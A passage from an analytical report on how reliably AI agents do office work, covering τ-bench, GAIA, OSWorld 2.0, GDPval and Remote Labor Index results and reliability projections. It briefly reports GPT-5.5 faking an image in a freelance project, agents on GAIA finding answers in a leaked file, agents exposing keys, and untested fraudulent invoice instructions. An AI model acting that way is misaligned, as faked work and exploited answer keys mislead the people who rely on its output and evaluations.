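| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Success rate | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
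| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Claude 3 Haiku was a small, cheap model even when it was new, so the comparison exaggerates the progress of the best models. Across all 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found moderate gains in reliability on τ-bench and barely any on GAIA. Princeton HAL reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 scores above GPT-5.2 in the table, but mainly because tool faults hurt GPT-5.2 unusually badly. The two models were almost equally consistent and predictable on GAIA.

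An agent can score high on outcome consistency by reliably failing. On GAIA, Claude 3 Haiku does this and scores 0.84, well above GPT-5.5's 0.60. As a model improves from nearly always failing to usually succeeding, its results vary more between runs for a while, so its consistency can fall even as it becomes more useful. On the dashboard, an agent that succeeds on 25.7% of GAIA tasks has the same overall reliability, 0.82, as one that succeeds on 76.2%.

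The number of tasks an agent gets right every time matters more to an office, and it can be calculated from the τ-bench scores. These are consistent with three runs per task, not the five the paper describes. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 runs (26 tasks run three times), but no whole number of successes in 130 runs (five times) gives that rate. A task with mixed results in three runs scores 0.11 for outcome consistency, so GPT-5.5's overall score of 0.829 means it had mixed results on exactly five tasks. It must then have succeeded in all three runs on 18 or 19 tasks, or about 70%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.2 did so on 12 or 13 tasks, and Claude 3 Haiku on one to three.

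Measured this way, the agents became much more dependable, although outcome consistency rose only from 0.76 to 0.83. The newer models also did much better than the first agents tested. In 2024, according to The Working Prototype's *build for reliability*, the best agents succeeded in all eight runs on fewer than 25% of τ-bench's retail tasks. This isn't a direct comparison, because those tasks were different and eight successes in a row are harder than three. With only 26 airline tasks, a single task changes GPT-5.5's figure by almost four percentage points.

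Of GPT-5.5's 16 failed runs, between six and nine were on tasks it failed every time. The rest were on tasks it completed in some runs but not others.

### The correction to the consistency score

Earlier editions of the dashboard gave much lower consistency scores because of a mistake in the formula. The formula divided the variance of an agent's results on a task by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. But it calculated the variance with *K* − 1 in the denominator, where *K* is the number of runs, so with five runs the ratio was 5/4 for every task with mixed results. Those tasks scored −0.25, which the program raised to zero, so four successes out of five got the same score as three. The researchers adopted the formula in the table after several readers pointed out the error.

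The faulty scores are still useful, because they equal the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed. In Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which covers 13 agents, that share ranges from 31% to 77%. In its *Consistency on GAIA*, the range is 52% to 72%. One agent succeeded in 78.5% of its τ-bench runs but had the same result every time on only half of the tasks, so it solved at most half of them all five times. Another had a similar success rate, 83.1%, but had the same result every time on 77% of tasks, so a buyer comparing only success rates would miss the difference in consistency.

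The corrected formula gives scores that are a little too high when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of succeeding on each attempt should score zero, but it would average 0.2 over five runs and 0.33 over three, because it sometimes succeeds or fails every time by luck.

Agents also varied in how they reached their results. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. This might not matter to an accounts office if the refund is right, but it would matter to an auditor who wants to know that the agent always checks the policy before it pays.

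### Knowing which tasks went wrong

An agent could make up for inconsistency by recognising its doubtful cases and passing them to a clerk. This requires discrimination, which means being less confident in the cases it gets wrong than in those it gets right. Good calibration, where confidence matches accuracy on average, is not enough.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refunds, gets 900 right and reports 90% confidence in every one. It is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use its confidence to find the 100 errors. A second agent also gets 900 right, but it reports 99% confidence in 800 refunds, eight of which are wrong, and 54% in the other 200, 92 of which are wrong. It is equally well calibrated, and its office can send the 200 doubtful refunds to clerks and issue the other 800 without review. The error rate among those 800 is 1%, far below the 7% needed to make reviewing a $60 refund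 worthwhile.

The second agent's discrimination is 0.90, counting ties as half, while pure guessing gives 0.5. Real agents fall between the two, and where they fall greatly affects how much work they could do alone. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 has a success rate of 79.5% and a discrimination of 0.72. If its confidence in successes and in failures follows two bell curves of equal width, it would have to hand over about three quarters of its tasks to cut its error rate on the rest to 7%. With a discrimination of 0.90, it would have to hand over only about a quarter.

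Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but stagnated on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. The GAIA agent with the highest success rate, 79.2%, had a discrimination of 0.57, so its confidence scores would give an office almost no help in finding the fifth of tasks it failed. The agent ranked most reliable on GAIA had a lower success rate, 68.5%, but a discrimination of 0.80.

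The improvement on τ-bench started from a very low level. When agents declined the tasks in which they had least confidence, most models on τ-bench were no more accurate than if they had declined tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, most models showed some ability to choose which tasks to decline, but that ability wasn't increasing. GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 on τ-bench looks better than these results would suggest, but it rests on only 16 failed runs and could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction.

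Errors in a test can make agents look worse at judging themselves than they are. An agent that solves a task correctly and says so will seem overconfident if the answer key is wrong. An earlier edition of Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* page, which covers the model at a high reasoning setting, reports calibration of 0.81 and discrimination of 0.75 on the 26 verified airline tasks. Princeton HAL reports 0.68 and 0.62 on all 50 tasks. Other benchmarks with unchecked answers may have the same problem.

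A more serious problem for offices is that the agents rated their confidence after they had finished, when a real refund would already have gone out. By then they had also seen how the customer reacted, which Rabanser and colleagues suggest may have helped them on τ-bench. An agent paying suppliers would have to judge its chances of success before sending the money, usually with no customer in the conversation, so these scores may overstate how well it would do so.

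A separate predictor could estimate when an agent is likely to be wrong. *PredictaBoard*, by Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, proposes a way to test how well such predictors, which it calls assessors, anticipate a language model's errors on particular prompts. The aim is to find a "safe zone" of prompts on which errors are rare. Rabanser and colleagues tested only self-rated confidence, because firms that reach the leading models through a standard interface cannot see the models' internal signals, and other methods need extra data or a second model. A firm with thousands of past refunds already has much of the data it would need to train a predictor, so it may still be able to use selective autonomy despite the poor results for self-rated confidence.

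### Reworded requests, broken tools and wrong refunds

Rewording the instructions hurt 13 of the 15 agents more than either format changes or technical faults did, averaged over the two benchmarks. The median robustness score was 0.87 for rewording, 0.96 for format changes and 1.00 for faults. A score of 0.87 means an agent that normally succeeds on 80% of tasks would succeed on about 70% after the rewording.

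The comparison makes rewording look too harmful relative to tool faults, because the fault test was much milder than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the program around the tools retries each faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time. A fault therefore reaches the agent in about 2% of calls, and an agent that makes ten calls has roughly a one-in-five chance of encountering one. The near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how agents would cope with an outage lasting several hours.

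Rewording did less damage on τ-bench than on GAIA, and GPT-5.5 lost nothing on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a service agent has only a few valid actions, so a small misunderstanding is less likely to lead to a mistake. On GAIA, an agent that reads the question slightly differently may start a completely different search. This favours routine work, where a written procedure also limits what the agent can sensibly do.

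In an office, a badly worded request can arrive on the same day that a supplier changes its invoice layout and the server is slow. The Princeton team tested such conditions one at a time. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) combines them in a function, *R*(*k*, ε, λ), where *k* is the number of repeated runs, ε is the strength of the changes to the task and λ is the intensity of the faults. The faults include responses that arrive incomplete and data whose structure has changed. It tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are too old to show how current agents handle the combination.

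The safety results cover the mistakes that matter most in an accounts office. On τ-bench, the GPT-4o judge checked for unauthorised changes to bookings, accounts opened without proper identity checks, agents that customers talked out of following a policy, and transactions with the wrong amount. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 50 of its 78 runs. GPT-5.2 did so in four and GPT-5.5 in five, a difference too small to be meaningful.

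Five runs in 78 is 6.4%, so a firm whose agent handled 1,000 such requests a week could expect a broken rule in about 64 of them. The severity scores imply that at least one of GPT-5.5's five violations was in the most serious class. But the judge, GPT-4o, is less capable than many of the agents it was judging, and Rabanser and colleagues list human checks of its verdicts as future work. A few mistaken verdicts would change these rates a lot. The success rates don't depend on the judge because they are based on the final database.

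### Whether enough capability makes reliability irrelevant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that improving models guarantees reliability only once an agent is always right, and therefore perfectly consistent. They say no current agent is near that point, and that two agents with equal success rates can fail in very different ways. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that agents working autonomously in high-stakes settings must succeed 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before it stops mattering how they fail. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach that rate.

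The accounts office's break-even success rates, about 99.91% for supplier payments and 93% for $60 refunds, support them on payments but not on refunds. For tasks where every error costs little, rising success rates could be enough on their own, even if the errors are completely unpredictable.

The headline comparison between accuracy and reliability also makes progress on reliability look slower than it was. The researchers designed their reliability measures so that a higher success rate would not automatically raise them. Robustness, a third of the overall reliability score, was already close to its maximum on τ-bench in 2024 (0.98 for Claude 3 Haiku), so it had little room to rise. The comparison changes if each score is measured by how far it falls short of perfect. Between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, the failure rate on τ-bench fell by 74%, and the gap between the reliability score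 and 1 shrank by about 60%. On GAIA, the failure rate fell by 57%, but the reliability gap shrank by only about a third.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that although reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, its progress may not be slow. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability within three years. They reject that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. Little data supports either the straight line or their alternative. But they chose their measures before running the experiments, so they could not have picked the ones that had improved least.

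The weaker results on GAIA may be partly due to the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and returns their output to it. The study used one scaffold for each benchmark, and for GAIA it used the group's own HAL Generalist Agent. On CORE-Bench Hard, a test of scientific programming, Princeton HAL's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page reports a success rate of 33% with that scaffold and 42% with another. Princeton HAL reports that the same model reached 78% with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 95.5% after people corrected the grading. A firm that buys a finished agent might therefore find its reliability quite different from what the study measured, even with the same model.

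The GAIA scaffold had faults of its own. Before the final version of the paper, the researchers discovered that agents could find the answers in a file on the test computer or on websites that copied the benchmark. A missing piece of software had also made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet, and such failures are perfectly consistent even though the model doesn't cause them. The researchers fixed these problems, but the problems are another reason to give the τ-bench results more weight when judging office work.

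### Models released since June 2026

The Princeton tests stop at models from May 2026. Shopot's *τ²-Bench Airline leaderboard* gives average success rates for some newer models on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude Fable 5 scores 79.9%, Claude Fable 5.1 79.2% and Claude Opus 5 78.8%, with standard deviations between 1.3 and 2.6 points. The leaderboard's provenance is uncertain, and it reports averages rather than pass^k.

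The small standard deviations hint that the agents fail largely the same tasks each time. This assumes that they measure the variation between complete runs of about 50 tasks. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of passing each task, the standard deviation would be 5.7 points, well above those reported. But models from three companies all score between 78.7% and 79.9%, so they may have reached a ceiling in the test. Many of the original airline tasks had errors, so some of the remaining failures may be due to faulty tasks rather than the agents.

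Aggarwal and colleagues' repeated runs of GPT-6 Astra are better evidence that agents have become more consistent. Only two of the 50 desktop tasks had mixed results. By the Princeton formula, the model's outcome consistency is (48 + 2 × 0.36)/50, or 0.97. The highest score on the Princeton dashboard, averaged over the two benchmarks, is 0.87. The tasks and scaffolds differ, so part of the gap may not be due to the model.

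## How agents do on realistic office work

Agents' scores vary widely on tests that cover more office work than airline refunds. By February 2026, experts rated the best AI system's documents at least as good as a professional's on 74% of tasks in one test. In another test a few months later, the best agent met that standard on 16% of freelance projects. Few tasks in either test resemble matching an invoice or issuing a refund. On the test closest to those jobs, the best agent succeeds 69% of the time, though the designers deliberately included awkward cases.

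### Short procedural tasks

That test is AutomationBench, built from business workflows by Zapier, whose software links office applications. The test has 600 public tasks across 47 simulated applications, according to *ShellBench* (2026), which compares a range of agent tests. The designers planted misleading records and set business rules the agent must follow, and a program checks the final state of the applications. A similar task in an accounts office would be posting an invoice when the ledger lists two suppliers with almost the same name. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, runs its own version and reports success rates of 69% for GPT-6 Astra, 67% for Grok 4.6 and 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

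A 31% failure rate is more than four times the break-even error rate for $60 refunds. But an office's error rate depends on what share of its cases involve misleading records. Suppose an agent fails 31% of the tasks that involve a misleading record and 1% of the others. If one refund in ten involves a misleading record, the agent gets 4% of refunds wrong, which is low enough for it to work without review. The break-even rate for supplier payments is much lower. Even an agent that made no mistakes on ordinary payments would exceed it if more than about one payment in 360 involved a misleading record.

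Agents also do worse when they have to ask for information. *CRMArena-Pro* (2025) tested agents on work with customer records. The leading agents succeeded on about 58% of tasks when a single message started the work, but on only about 35% when they had to obtain information over several turns of conversation. They did best at executing set workflows, the skill nearest to routine work, where the top agents exceeded 83% on single-message tasks. These agents are well over a year old, so the success rates are out of date, but the gap suggests that an office can get better results by collecting information before the agent starts. For example, a form could require customers to enter the order number and the reason for the return, so that the agent doesn't have to ask for them.

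The same agents showed little awareness of confidentiality, and prompts that improved it often lowered their success rate. An agent might therefore issue the right refund but also disclose confidential information to the customer. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a newer set of 555 customer-records tasks from Salesforce, assesses both whether the agent followed policy and whether it reached the right outcome.

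Strict marking can also make agents look worse than they are. ThinkingBox-Bench has 516 support tasks for businesses such as an online shop, a car insurer and a hotel-booking service. An agent passes only if the final records match the reference. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) explains that an agent can therefore make the right decision and still fail because it entered a nonstandard value in a field. A nonstandard refund code might be harmless, or it might cause the refund to be left out of the month's accounts. An office would have to decide which of these mismatches count as errors before calculating an error rate.

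An older test, *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), simulated a small software firm, with internal websites and coworkers to talk to, and gave agents 175 tasks that its staff might do. The best agent completed 30% of them, mostly the simpler ones. This figure is a poor guide to clerical work today because some of the tasks were programming and the agent is now old.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, promotes the model for filling in online forms and updating customer records. The model's AutomationBench score suggests that it can usually do these tasks, but a company would still need to know which records it gets wrong.

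### Long computer workflows

Agents do worse when a task takes a person an hour or more and runs across several programs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 108 such tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes for tasks in the original OSWorld. The agent works from screenshots, using ordinary desktop programs and imitation websites for email, banking and team chat. Each task has an average of about 27 checkpoints. Programs check most of them, and AI judges account for about 12% of the total score. According to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, but it also gets a partial score for the share it passes.

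When the test launched in June 2026, the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. Each attempt cost about $72, or roughly $350 per completed task. Claude Opus 5 now leads the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, with 44.3% of tasks completed and a partial score of 77.7%. Snorkel AI, a data company that supports the project, also lists a Claude Opus 5 result of 31.4% under the same settings, so something besides those settings has a large effect on the results. The leaderboard doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so the best current agent may do better.

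Longer tasks had lower completion rates in the launch results. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes. No model in the comparison exceeded 10% on tasks of 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any longer task. The agents also failed most of the shorter tasks, so length is only part of the problem. They operated the programs competently but lost track of instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes.

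*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on specialist work. More than 250 experts helped to build the test, many by submitting projects that had taken them days or weeks. One task is to turn a company's annual report into a structured set of financial data and check the data against the report. Others involve circuit boards, brain scans and visual effects. When the test launched in June 2026, the strongest agent passed fewer than half of the tasks in the easiest tier and under 10% in the hardest.

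In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of the later version's 122 public tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passes 43.4%. Only 19 of those tasks are in business and finance, and one of the 19 is to build a model for pricing stock options. A legal task in which the agent calculates fees from a billing register under set rules is closer to routine work. Because the overall pass rate combines this task with unrelated work such as brain imaging, it is a poor guide to how well an agent would handle invoices in an accounts office.

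### How 70% of the marks can be worth nothing

Partial scores on these tests are much higher than the completion rates because they give credit for unfinished work. Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, but its average partial score across all the tasks was 77.7%. It therefore averaged about 60% on the tasks it didn't complete.

One *OSWorld 2.0* task is to submit an employee's expense claim through an old reimbursement website. The agent gets a guide to the procedure and has to find the evidence in emails, bank records and an earlier claim. The table divides the task into parts, with invented weights, and shows one way an agent could score 70%.

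| Part of the claim | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the guide's account codes and upload rules | 15 | 15 |
| Find the employee's details in an earlier claim | 15 | 15 |
| Read the amounts on the receipts | 20 | 20 |
| Match the receipts with the bank charges | 20 | 20 |
| Revise the claim after a new email arrives | 10 | 0 |
| Ask the employee about an inconsistency | 10 | 0 |
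| Review and submit the claim | 10 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** |

The agent has done most of the work, but the employee gets no money because nobody has submitted the claim. If the agent submitted it with the old amount and the inconsistency still in it, its score could rise to 80%, but the result would be worse because the company would pay the wrong amount. An abandoned draft only takes up some of a clerk's time.

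The 70% draft may be valuable if a clerk is available to finish it. She can answer the email, ask the employee and submit the claim if she knows which parts of the draft to trust. If she has to recheck every receipt, she saves much less time. Partial scores are therefore some evidence of how much an agent can help staff, but very little evidence of whether it can work without them.

An expense claim is routine work, but this one is hard because information is missing, the facts change halfway through and the evidence conflicts. Many real claims have none of these complications, and an agent could probably handle them far more often than it completes *OSWorld 2.0* tasks. But it would have to recognise the complicated claims and pass them on, a skill that Rabanser and colleagues found weak in agents. *OSWorld 2.0* provides little evidence about this skill, since only six of its 108 tasks require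 the agent to ask the user something.

### Experts' preferences and clients' standards

Some office work has no single correct result for a program to check. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, experienced professionals wrote and completed the tasks. Other experts compare an AI system's work with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI, describes some of the tasks. In one, a service representative at a government agency answers an email inquiry about a savings plan. In another, an account manager prepares a quote from a price list. This is ordinary office work, but the tasks take about seven hours on average.

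When *GDPval* appeared, the best model was Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat professionals in 47% of comparisons, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with experts preferring its work in 60% of comparisons and calling a tie in 14%. Artificial Analysis has since tested newer models on the public tasks, and its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866 points. But those points compare models only with one another, so they can't show how far ahead of the professionals the models are.

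The 74% measures expert preference, so it can't be used as the success rate in the break-even formula. An expert may prefer the better-written of two emails even if it gives the customer a wrong figure, and may reject one that was usable. An office that sends such emails without review needs to know how many contain a costly mistake. The worker ratings for text tasks in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) are also judgments by experienced people, not counts of errors in use.

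*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. In one project, the client supplied a voiceover and wanted a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and the mean was 28.9, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

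When the benchmark launched, the best agent met the standard on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a best result of 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5. These results are weak evidence against automating invoices, because almost none of the projects are clerical. The researchers chose projects whose results people could judge by looking or listening, so they are largely design, video, music and 3D models.

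In an experiment more relevant to unattended work, the Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. The center tuned the agent to match human verdicts on older models, then used it to judge newer ones. The agent accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%, so at least 65% of the projects the agent accepted fell below the human standard. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and a reviewer could catch the fake only by opening the 3D model it supposedly showed. Checking a refund against an order is much easier, but a company should still compare a second agent's verdicts with its reviewers' before replacing them.

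### Why the scores are so far apart

The table sets out the main differences. It gives the best score at launch where one is available for the same measure.

| Test | Typical work | Time for a skilled person | What counts as success | Best at launch | Latest best found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench, Artificial Analysis version | Short business workflows | Not stated | Correct final records | Not stated | 69% |
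| *GDPval* | Professional documents | 7 hours (mean) | Experts prefer it or call a tie | 47% | 74% |
| *OSWorld 2.0* | Workflows across several programs | 1.6 hours (median) | Passes every checkpoint | 20.6% | 44.3% |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | Specialist projects | Often days or weeks | Matches a hidden reference | Below 50% on the easiest tier | 45.9% (version 1.1) |
| *Remote Labor Index* | Freelance design and media projects | 11.5 hours (median) | A client would accept it as equal to the freelancer's | 2.5% | 15.8% |

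Task length doesn't explain why agents do better on some benchmarks than others. Agents score far higher on *GDPval* than on *OSWorld 2.0*, even though *GDPval* tasks take people longer. In the *Remote Labor Index*, the newest models did no worse on long projects than on short ones, though even the best agent succeeded on only about 38 projects, so this finding rests on few successes. The Center for AI Safety concludes that time horizons don't suit such varied work. Length seems to matter more when tasks are of the same kind, as in *OSWorld 2.0*, than when they range from song arrangements to spreadsheets.

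The information an agent receives probably matters more. Brand and Burnham point out that each *GDPval* task comes with only the files it needs. APEX-Agents, a set of tasks in banking, consulting and law, mixes the relevant files with unrelated ones. In February 2026 the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%, against 74% on *GDPval*, even though the APEX-Agents tasks take people only about two hours. The scores aren't directly comparable, because the two tests cover different work and APEX-Agents requires specific facts to be correct. But a real office is more like APEX-Agents, with old invoices, duplicate suppliers and half-finished orders in the same system.

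Test designers also choose tasks that agents find hard. The APEX-Agents team used language models to make its tasks more difficult, and Brand and Burnham can't tell how much less like ordinary work this made them. Snorkel AI's *Benchmarks for what frontier AI hasn't solved* describes its collection as built around "the tasks today's agents still break down on". The company reports a best score of 18.4% on its test of revenue operations, the administration behind sales, and 25.1% on its test of financial workflows. Scores on tasks chosen for their difficulty may be far below the success rate on a normal week's invoices, so they can't be used to estimate it.

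### How people do on the same tasks

In most of these tests, people set the standard but aren't scored themselves. Two people worked through each *OSWorld 2.0* task before the team accepted it, and the team removed tasks that proved impossible or ambiguous. That check shows the tasks can be done, but not how often a clerk would pass all 27 checkpoints at the first attempt. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the hidden reference is an expert's finished work that went through several rounds of review, more than most accounts departments give an invoice.

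*GDPval* does allow an indirect comparison. If two equally good professionals did the same tasks and the judges called 14% of comparisons a tie, each professional would win 43%. Each would therefore win or tie 57% of comparisons, while GPT-5.2 Pro won or tied 74%. Judging by the judges' preferences, the model was clearly ahead of the professionals on these tasks.

By the same reasoning, the human benchmark for the *Remote Labor Index* should be below 100%. A second freelancer of equal skill would sometimes produce a less attractive advertisement than the first, and might score not much above 50%. The 15.8% is still far below that, but the gap is smaller than a comparison with 100% suggests.

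*OfficeQA Pro* is still one of the few direct comparisons of people and agents, and its annotators were less accurate than the agents at finding figures in financial documents. To compare the two on invoices and refunds, an office would have to grade a sample of its clerks' work in the same way as the agent's.

### How fast the scores have risen

Scores have risen quickly on every test with comparable results. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the best completion rate more than doubled within about four months of launch. On *GDPval*, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The best score was 47% in autumn 2025 and 74% in February 2026. The best rate on the *Remote Labor Index* rose sixfold in under eight months.

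Some of the gains come from changes in the tests. The early *Remote Labor Index* runs had a one-hour limit and little of the right software. The newest runs had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised each draft. The launch score of 2.5% therefore probably understated what models could do. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* preserves the first version of that benchmark's leaderboard, in which Claude Opus 5.5 passed 38.2% of tasks. The same model passed 43.4% in version 1.1, which used a different set of tasks.

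Progress also looks slower when measured by failures, which someone else has to discover if the agent works unattended. The sixfold rise on the *Remote Labor Index* reduced the failure rate from 97.5% to 84.2%, or by about a seventh. On *OSWorld 2.0*, the failure rate fell by 30%. On AutomationBench, GPT-6 Astra's failure rate is about 22% lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but it would have to fall by more than a further three quarters to reach the 7% that the $60 refunds allow.

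A newer model can be worse at some tasks. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on its version of *GDPval*. Under the usual formula for such ratings, judges would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. An office that switches its agent to a newer model should therefore retest the agent on each type of task before letting it work unsupervised.

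### What a perfect score would prove

Brand and Burnham expect agents to become more useful as their scores rise on GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index. But they think even perfect scores would show only that people could delegate separate tasks, not that an agent could take over a whole job. The test tasks come with clear instructions and no history, and nobody changes the request halfway through. Brand and Burnham predict that people would spend more time planning, delegating and checking. If so, an agent could saturate all three tests while a person still approved everything it produced.

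This objection is weaker for invoices and refunds than for consulting. A refund is already a separate task with a written policy, so an office can delegate it without handing over a whole job. For such work, a high score on AutomationBench or a customer-records test would be much better evidence than one on *GDPval*.

An agent can also cause harm while completing a task. In *OSWorld 2.0*, an agent might upload a software project as instructed but expose a password-like key in one of its files. *OSWorld 2.0* reports such side effects separately, so they don't reduce the completion rate. Of the seven tests of professional work that *ShellBench* reviews, including *GDPval*, APEX-Agents and *TheAgentCompany*, only AutomationBench has a safety component. The other six don't test, for example, whether an agent would follow a fraudulent instruction in an invoice.

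Leaked answers are another risk. Sun and colleagues published only 150 of their 1,490 tasks so that developers can't train models on the rest. But the 122 tasks on the version 1.1 leaderboard are public, so a very high score there would need confirmation on private tasks.

The tests are also too small to show the reliability needed where errors are expensive. By the reasoning behind Lonkar's 3,000 error-free trials, an agent with a perfect score on the 108 tasks of *OSWorld 2.0* could still have an error rate as high as about 2.7%, and one with a perfect score on 600 AutomationBench tasks could have a rate as high as 0.5%. Either rate would be low enough for $60 refunds if the office's refunds resembled the tasks in the test. To show that an agent meets the 0.09% limit for $5,000 supplier payments, an office would need about 3,500 consecutive error-free payments to its own suppliers, including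 unusual payments.

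## What measured trends imply for 2031 and 2036

Whether agents will be fit to work alone in 2031 or 2036 depends on how fast they improve from their 2026 level. Two research groups have measured improvement for long enough to extend their trends. If the pace stays constant, one trend reaches 99% success on ordinary text-based work in the late 2030s. The other reaches 99% by about 2028 on software tasks that take a skilled person a full working day. Most of the gap arises because AI systems' success rates fall much more steeply with task length in one dataset than in the other.

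### Workers' ratings of AI-written answers

Mertens and colleagues of the research group MIT FutureTech started from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. They used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a worker's time, and GPT-5 to turn each task into concrete scenarios of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. Then 41 models released from June 2023 to August 2025 wrote answers of up to 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers without being told that AI had written them. The July 2026 version of the study has 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks. The researchers had discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of problems such as failed attention checks and implausible answers.

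Raters scored each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would see it. A 7 means the answer is "minimally sufficient" without edits, an 8 that it is of average quality and a 9 that it is superior. Mertens and colleagues count 7 or more as a success, so a clumsily worded reply that gives a customer the right refund amount would pass. For models released since the start of 2025, their fitted curves imply success on about 65% of 1.5-hour tasks at that threshold, 55% if answers must be at least average and 31% if they must be superior.

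By the lowest of these standards, leading models succeeded on roughly 60% of 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and on more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. *How will AI automation hit*, Murray's summary for MIT Sloan, reports that failure rates halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Success rates were only six or seven percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long. Mertens and colleagues project that, if the pace continues, leading models will reach success rates of 88% to 97% on most text-based tasks by 2030.

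The April version of the study had about half as many tasks and 17,000 ratings. It estimated a halving time of 2.4 to 3.2 years and projected 80% to 95% success by 2029. The extra data made the trend slightly faster, but part of the rise in the projection comes from moving the target year.

Success also varied by occupation in the April version, from 47% for legal tasks to 73% for the text-based part of installation and repair work. Office and administrative support scored 63%, and business and financial operations 57%. These averages include old and small models, so the best current models would do better. At the July version's rate of improvement, office support would reach a given success rate about four months before the average task, finance about four months after it, and legal work only about 16 months after it.

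Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because it assumes that progress continues at its recent pace. Developers have already increased computing power by several orders of magnitude, and further increases may cost too much. Better algorithms and faster chips may also come more slowly. The survey also left out obstacles that a firm would face. It gave the models all the information they needed and required them only to write, not to find an order in a cluttered system, post an entry to a ledger or send money.

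### Extending the MIT trend

Suppose the failure rate was 30% in August 2025 and keeps halving every *h* years. After *t* years it is

failure rate = 30% × 0.5^(*t*/*h*), with *h* between 2.2 and 2.8.

The end of 2031 is about 6.4 years after that starting point. By then the failure rate would have halved 2.3 to 2.9 times, to 4–6%, for a success rate of 94–96%. By the end of 2036 the success rate would be 98–99%. Going from 30% failure to 1% takes 4.9 halvings, so the trend would reach 99% success between 2036 and 2039.

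The curve that Mertens and colleagues fitted gives earlier dates. In their model, the odds of success (the number of successes per failure) grow by about 50% a year. At that pace, a 30% failure rate halves in a little over two years, and a failure rate that is already low halves every 1.7 years. For 1.5-hour tasks, the curve reaches 97% success at the end of 2031, passes 99% in 2034, and reaches 99.6% at the end of 2036.

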